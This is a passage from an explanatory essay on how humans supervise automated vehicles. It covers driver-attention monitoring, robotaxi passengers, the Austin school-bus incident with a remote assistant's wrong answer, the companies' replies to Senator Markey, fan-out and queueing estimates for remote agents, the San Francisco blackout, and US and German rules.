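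Haufe and colleagues later repeated the experiment in a real car on a test track, with similar results, and the method still worked when drivers also had to deal with spoken messages. The messages were a useful test of distraction, but drivers could listen to them while watching the road, which they couldn't do with a television programme. In both experiments the relevant brain activity began after the driver saw the car in front slow down. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact, so a system that gained 130 milliseconds would still have braked more than half a second too late.

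Another difficulty for EEG-based braking assistants is that the car can detect obstacles itself. Volvo's factory system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact without any input from the driver. A brain signal could help when the driver recognizes a danger that the sensors miss, such as a child about to run out from behind a van. Testing this would require comparing EEG-based braking with a car's existing automatic braking, using hazards that the car's sensors can't detect.

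### Watching the driver instead

A more practical use of implicit signals is checking whether the driver is paying attention. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that tracked the driver's attention. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a supervisor a report. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two.

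Ordinary cars increasingly have similar systems. The European Union's General Safety Regulation has been phasing in distraction warnings since July 2024. Above 50 km/h, the car must warn drivers who look down, such as at a phone, for more than 3.5 seconds; between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also gives credit for detecting repeated short glances, since a driver can avoid a limit on single glances by looking up briefly every three seconds.

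In Tempe, Vasquez looked down six seconds before impact, so such a warning, given after 3.5 seconds, would have come 2.5 seconds before impact, at the same moment as Volvo's collision warning. If she had taken three seconds to react, as she had earlier, she would have reacted half a second after hitting Herzberg. A driver who looked up and braked within about 1.4 seconds of the warning could have stopped in time.

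The earlier warnings would have mattered more. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, seven of Vasquez's downward glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. The 26.5-second glance came more than 20 minutes before the crash, so a chime and a report to a supervisor at that point would have left plenty of time to call her and stop the test. Unlike an ErrP decoder, a gaze monitor can detect a lapse in supervision before the machine makes an error, and it doesn't depend on the driver noticing anything.

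The quality of driver monitoring varies a lot between cars. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, rated the safeguards of 14 systems that steer and control speed but still need constant supervision. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. Some systems mainly checked whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, which is weak evidence of where the driver is looking.

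Even a perfect gaze monitor can't show whether the driver will act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in a test-track experiment, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. Seventy-six people supervised a highly reliable automated car and were reminded to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The reminders worked. Then the car approached an obstacle, either a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and did not brake. Twenty-one people (28%) hit it while looking at it.

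The supervisors had noticed the obstacle but apparently expected the car to deal with it, so the intervention failed at the second step. An ErrP decoder would probably have detected nothing until very late, since people don't register an error while they still expect the machine to act correctly. This is perhaps the strongest evidence against effortless feedback in cars, because these supervisors were awake, had been warned about the system's limits and were looking at the problem.

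### Passengers as supervisors

A robotaxi has no safety driver, so the only people inside are passengers. Nobody has trained them or asked them to watch the road, and many take a taxi because they are unfit to drive.

Some robotaxi riders fall asleep. The Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) describes a man who dozed off in a Waymo on his way home from a party. His trip took six minutes. A remote assistant tried to wake him through the car's speakers and then called 911, and firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip had ended. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and the city's police and firefighters call the incidents "sleepers".

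Company protocols often require an emergency call if a rider doesn't respond. If the remote assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls end with someone going to hospital. Responding to all of them may be justified in case one is a heart attack, but it keeps crews from other patients. A cabin sensor that detected breathing could rule out the worst cases, and would be a better use of implicit signals than one that tried to read a passenger's opinion of the driving.

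Passengers who are awake can notice a great deal. In May 2026 a rider posted a recording from a Waymo and wrote that the car had driven through the cones of a freeway construction zone and swerved around large trucks. He was frightened and "felt utterly helpless" (SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026)). Waymo suspended its freeway service and recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because the software could take them into a closed construction zone and keep going (CNA's *Uber, Waymo end robotaxi partnership in Phoenix*). By the end of July it had updated the software and was returning to freeways.

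Of the car cases, this one is closest to the situation Rus described. By the rider's account, he noticed the error, judged it correctly, and badly wanted the car to stop. He needed a command that would override the car's own assessment of the road, or a person who could take charge of the car, rather than a faster way to express himself. Waymo's passengers can ask the car to pull over, and it then looks for a suitable place, but it may choose a poor one if its software hasn't detected that it is in a closed construction zone.

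Giving passengers a true emergency stop has risks too. A car that halts in a fast lane may cause a worse crash than the one its passenger feared, and a drunk or angry passenger could stop it for no good reason. Using an involuntary signal would make needless stops more likely. A nervous rider might react strongly to every passing lorry, and the car would also have to distinguish fear of its driving from fear caused by something the rider was watching on a phone.

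Companies have instead given passengers easy ways to reach a person. Waymo's riders can contact support staff through a tablet in the car, and Zoox's can press an emergency call button overhead, on a screen or in an app (Jalopnik's *Waymo Riders Are Falling Asleep, Finding Trash, Giving Birth*). Sometimes the passenger doesn't have to press anything. In December 2025, a woman gave birth in a Waymo on her way to a San Francisco hospital. The car detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant checked on her and called first responders.

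## Supervising robotaxis from a distance: the Austin school bus

The remote assistants who try to wake sleeping riders also answer questions from the cars. On 12 January 2026, an assistant gave a wrong answer to a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children. There was no crash. The car had already stopped and needed only a one-word answer, so an easier way for the assistant to signal would have done little to improve the exchange.

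### One word on East Oltorf Street

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that the agency may still revise, gives the order of events. At about 7:55 on a clear morning, the bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of a road with no central divider. Its red lights were strobing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers who approach such a bus to stop and stay stopped. The Waymo, which had nobody inside, came from the other direction and stopped before anyone else did. Then:

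1. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another vehicle overtook the Waymo and passed the bus.
4. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
5. The Waymo set off and passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out.
6. The vehicle behind the Waymo followed it.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and people were presumably driving the other five.

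The software helped flag the problem by stopping the car and sending the agent a question. The car received the agent's answer and acted on it, but the agent had misjudged the scene.

An ErrP decoder would have had nothing to detect when the agent answered, because the agent presumably believed that "no" was correct. If the agent was still watching a few seconds later, they might have reacted to the car driving past the stop arms, but by then it was already passing the bus.

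### What the agent could see

The NTSB has not yet published the agent's view of the street or the agent's explanation. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies about their remote staff. In the report that followed, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office asks whether the agent received an outdated picture or lacked a US driving licence.

Neither explanation seems likely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for the company's US centres. The NTSB says the bus was already signalling when the Waymo stopped, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown the stop arms. Waymo told Markey that its overseas agents hold local licences instead of US ones, but this agent was working in Michigan.

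The picture may have been poor for other reasons. The car was facing east about half an hour after sunrise, so glare is possible. A still image could also have caught the strobing lights between flashes, although the arms would still have been visible. And if the agent could see other drivers passing the bus, the agent may have taken that as evidence that the bus wasn't loading. These are guesses until the NTSB reports.

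### How the question was framed

The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could therefore mean that it was another vehicle, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or perhaps that the agent couldn't see any signals. The NTSB does not say whether the agent could have answered "can't tell".

The question was also about a fact, although the answer decided what the car did. An agent asked to approve "drive past this bus" may look more carefully than one asked to label a picture. The safest design would keep the car stopped until somebody confirms that the stop arms have folded back in.

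A reliable agent isn't enough to make "no" a safe answer, because the car only asks when it already has some reason to suspect a signalling bus. Suppose that 90% of the vehicles that trigger this question really are school buses with active signals, and that agents answer correctly 98% of the time (both figures are invented). The chance that the signals are active despite a "no" is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.16$$

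So about one "no" in six would be wrong. That is far too many, because passing a bus while it loads could kill a child, and waiting takes only a minute or so. If a second agent independently gave the same answer, the chance of error would fall to about 0.4%. But two agents looking into the same glare would probably make the same mistake, so the second would need a different camera angle or a later picture.

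### Could the car have refused?

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told him that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo wrote to him that its software can reject an agent's suggestions, and gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances.

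The assurances were always narrower than they sounded. When an agent suggests a path, the car can check it against what its sensors detect and reject one that would hit a cyclist. When an agent answers a question of fact, the car has less to check the answer against, because it sent the question to settle that fact. The Waymo would probably still have braked for a child its sensors could detect. But children can step out from in front of a bus, where drivers and sensors can't see them until late. That is a good reason to make everyone stop whether or not a child is visible.

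The software had some evidence of its own, since the car had stopped for the bus and the stop arms were still out when it set off. A more cautious design could ask again when a "no" contradicts such evidence. The NTSB has not said how Waymo's software weighed the answer against that evidence.

### Keeping the software fault apart

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses since the previous September for a different reason, a software fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the US road safety regulator NHTSA published from Waymo's submission, traces the fault to a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Because of the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the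 road.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a fix that prioritized staying put over getting out of the way. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. The recall report doesn't mention remote agents.

The Austin incident happened in January, eight weeks after the recall fix was complete. The car drove on after a remote agent told it that no signals were active, and better software predictions about buses would not correct that agent's error. The software also contributed, because it reduced the scene to a yes-or-no question and accepted the answer, but the recall addressed a different weakness.

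Austin's school district had already asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children board and leave buses. *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the regulator (Topka, 2025), mentions 19 incidents that the district had documented by late November. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo refused the district's request and had received at least four violations since its update. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop driving if there is proof that its software is breaking traffic law. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

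Waymo says in its defence that it handles thousands of school bus encounters a week, has had no collisions in these incidents and does better than human drivers. It cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. But people drive far more cars past far more buses, so a fair comparison needs the number of encounters for both Waymo and human drivers. The district's request covered only a few hours a day, which makes Waymo's refusal harder to defend.

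The software fix may not have been enough either. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator opened a recall query in November 2026 to check whether the fix had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was in place (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

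The regulator wants to identify the causes of the later incidents, so it will need to know how many followed a wrong answer from an agent. Those incidents may call for a better-worded question rather than a better bus detector. The NTSB is investigating at least two more cases, one from 14 January and, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, one from 25 March.

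### Advice and direct control

Waymo calls its system remote assistance. A distant person advises the vehicle, which keeps control of its own driving. In remote driving, the person controls the vehicle's motion directly. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the advice to phoning a friend.

The companies give several reasons for limiting staff to advice. A car that drives itself doesn't need a perfect connection. Motional's cars, for instance, bring themselves to a safe stop if they lose the connection. Aurora also cites security. Its trucks don't accept steering, braking or acceleration commands from outside, so a hacker who broke into the link couldn't drive one.

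The drawback is that a car may stay stuck until somebody comes to fetch it. Tesla therefore lets its staff take direct control as a last resort, to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a field worker. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Markey's office says a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 8.7 metres at 65 mph. The cap is therefore a sensible precaution, but Tesla did not disclose its actual delay.

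Waymo also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained agent can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it from a fast road onto the shoulder. Waymo told Markey that it had never used the tool outside training.

The distinction between advice and control is about who steers, but the person or machine that steers doesn't always make the decision. The agent in Michigan couldn't operate the Waymo's brakes, but the agent's answer determined whether the car stayed behind the stop arms.

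Advice-only assistance avoids the problem that led to the Tempe crash, because agents don't have to watch a car for hours in case it fails. They wait in a shared pool for requests, which typically take seconds to handle. But an agent who joins a scene for a few seconds hasn't seen what happened before, much like Bainbridge's operators at the start of a shift. And, as with factory robots, software that makes an error with high confidence may not send a request.

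Some requests from a car require a remote agent to do more than give an opinion. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb. The child had minor injuries.

### What the companies told Markey

The table combines the companies' letters with the follow-up answers in the report from Markey's office. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the agent. Delays are averages unless the table gives another measure.

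| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
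| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 ms |

Markey's office treats the differences in delay as a serious risk, arguing that every millisecond may count when a car is in danger. That would be true of remote driving, but it is much less convincing for a stopped car whose agent takes several seconds to look at the picture and answer. Waymo says it doesn't design these requests to help a car avoid a collision, which the car has to do by itself. The office is more convincing when it says that nobody has established how much delay is safe for remote assistance, so each company sets its own limit.

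Waymo is the only one of the seven with agents overseas. About half its agents work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence, not a US one. Markey's office objects that traffic rules differ between countries, including those about school buses. But a licence is a weak guarantee, since the agent who made the mistake in Austin was in the United States. Testing every agent on the signals used in the cities they serve would address the risk more directly.

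Working hours may also affect judgement. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Motional evaluates its staff partly on how quickly they connect and resolve a request. That is reasonable because its cars may be blocking traffic, but it could encourage agents to answer before looking properly.

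None of the seven companies would say how often its vehicles need help. May Mobility argued that the figures wouldn't be comparable because companies count sessions differently. Waymo said that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Markey's office replies that the public can't judge how autonomous these cars are without knowing how often they need help.

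A raw count of requests would mix a request to check whether a passenger has left litter with one about a school bus. But Waymo could publish how many requests agents answered and what share of them changed what the car did, both of which Markey had asked about. For safety, the most informative figure would be how often an agent gave a wrong answer and the car followed it. Motional came closest to providing this when it said that its remote staff had never contributed to a crash or near-miss. It also said that unusual static obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but a share can fall even if the total number of interactions rises.

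Miller rejects the idea that Waymo's testimony about remote staff exposed something shameful, and wants people to talk openly about the partnership between humans and automated vehicles (*Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, 2026). Aurora compares its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. That comparison is a fair defense of using remote help, but it doesn't justify keeping the details private, which is Markey's main complaint. He accused the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency" and urged federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

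### How many cars one agent can serve

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can serve effectively. It depends on how long a robot can work alone and how long each request keeps the person busy:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{time alone between requests} + \text{time per request}}{\text{time per request}}$$

If a car drives alone for 4.5 minutes and then needs an agent for 30 seconds, the fan-out is 10, because nine other cars can drive alone while the agent helps one.

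In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Waymo does not publish the average time per request, but if it is 30 seconds, the 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute, or one per vehicle every 21 minutes. Not all the vehicles drive at once, and if half are charging or parked, the agents can handle a request from each of the other 1,500 about every 11 minutes.

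Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 400 miles a minute. At 140 requests a minute, the agents could answer one request for every 2.8 miles driven. The real rate may be far lower, since a company needs spare agents for busy periods. The staffing figures alone can't establish whether the cars need help on almost every trip or hardly ever. The request rate would settle the question, but it is undisclosed.

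Fan-out is an average, and requests don't arrive at regular intervals. The table below shows the average wait for an agent if requests arrive at random and take 30 seconds on average, with some taking much longer than others.

| Requests per minute | Share of capacity | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | Practically none |
| 126 | 90% | About 1 second |
| 139 | 99% | About 39 seconds |
| 154 | 110% | Grows by 6 seconds every minute |

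A large shared pool of agents works well until it is close to capacity, because one of the 70 agents is usually about to become free. When requests exceed capacity, the queue grows until the overload ends. After an hour at 154 requests a minute, 840 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take about six minutes to reach an agent.

The real system has less spare capacity than this, because the 70 include specialists who deal with collisions and the police, and agents can answer only the types of request Waymo has certified them to handle. Capacity would also tighten if the fleet grew faster than the staff. A Claims Journal headline mentions reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000. At that size, Waymo would need about 467 agents on duty to keep the February ratio of agents to cars. For 70 agents to handle the larger fleet with the same workload, each car would have to send 85% fewer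 requests. Waymo says requests per mile are already falling as its software improves.

Simultaneous requests are harder to handle. If 1,500 cars requested help at once, the last would wait nearly 11 minutes for an answer. Cars on different streets usually have different problems, but a few weeks before the Austin incident, many of Waymo's cars had the same problem at the same time.

### The San Francisco power failure

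On 20 December 2025 a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Lung and Carlson (2026) write in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the robotaxis froze and blocked other cars because the lights were out.

Waymo (2026) gives a more specific explanation in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from an agent and wait for the reply before proceeding. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their normal volume and replies slowed. Some cars waiting at dark intersections added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

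Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles passed through or stayed in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the Commission's definition of a stoppage, in which the car can't proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff retrieved the remaining cars, and Waymo knows of two that first responders had to move. The 1,593 stops include ordinary traffic delays, so the total overstates the number of cars waiting for agents.

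Fan-out shows how quickly such a queue can form. Suppose a car reaches a dark traffic light after every two minutes of driving and needs 30 seconds of an agent's time at each. The fan-out falls to 5, so 70 agents can serve only 350 cars. If all 829 cars were on the road, the agents could answer only 140 requests a minute, and each car would get an answer every 829 / 140 = 5.9 minutes. It would spend 2.5 of those minutes driving and being served, and the other 3.4 waiting at an intersection, long enough to count as a stoppage.

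These assumptions are rough. The 829 cars were probably never all there at once, and cars didn't request help at every dark traffic light. But the agents also had other cities to serve.

In this example, if clicking "yes" takes one of the 30 seconds, replacing the click with an instant brain signal would cut the wait by about 11 seconds. If agents could understand the scene and answer within 10 seconds in total, the queue would largely disappear. Making the scene easier to understand would therefore help far more than eliminating the click, unless the extra speed led to more answers like the one in Austin.

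Waymo's main remedies reduce the number of requests cars send to staff or help staff respond sooner to a surge. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and they can mark a whole region as having a blackout. One person's judgement then informs many cars, which works because the same blackout prompted their requests. A mistake in marking the region would also affect many cars, much as one bad takeover can affect a whole fleet of factory robots that learns from it.

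### Rules for remote staff

The US has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. His office also announced that he plans a bill that would regulate where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is acceptable and what companies have to report.

California divides the task between two agencies. In 2018, the Department of Motor Vehicles introduced rules for testing driverless cars, which required a communication link to a trained remote operator with the right class of driving licence. Nuro told Markey that the department reviews Nuro's California-based remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits. The statement doesn't cover assistants in other states, and none of Waymo's agents work in California.

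The Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, collects data on stoppages of two minutes or more. Such stoppages are one result of slow assistance, but the data would not reveal an incident like the one in Austin, where the problem was a wrong answer. Waymo argues that even when an agent helped during a stoppage, the help may not have been necessary. It also told the Commission that the power failure raised no safety or reliability issues that the Commission's current rulemaking needed to address.

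Germany regulates the relationship between the person and the vehicle more directly. Since 2021 its Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, the vehicle must refuse it and put itself in a safe state. The Act turns the assurance the American companies gave Markey into a legal duty. However, a vehicle can only refuse a manoeuvre if it detects the danger, so it might still pass a signalling school bus if it had just accepted that there wasn't one ahead.
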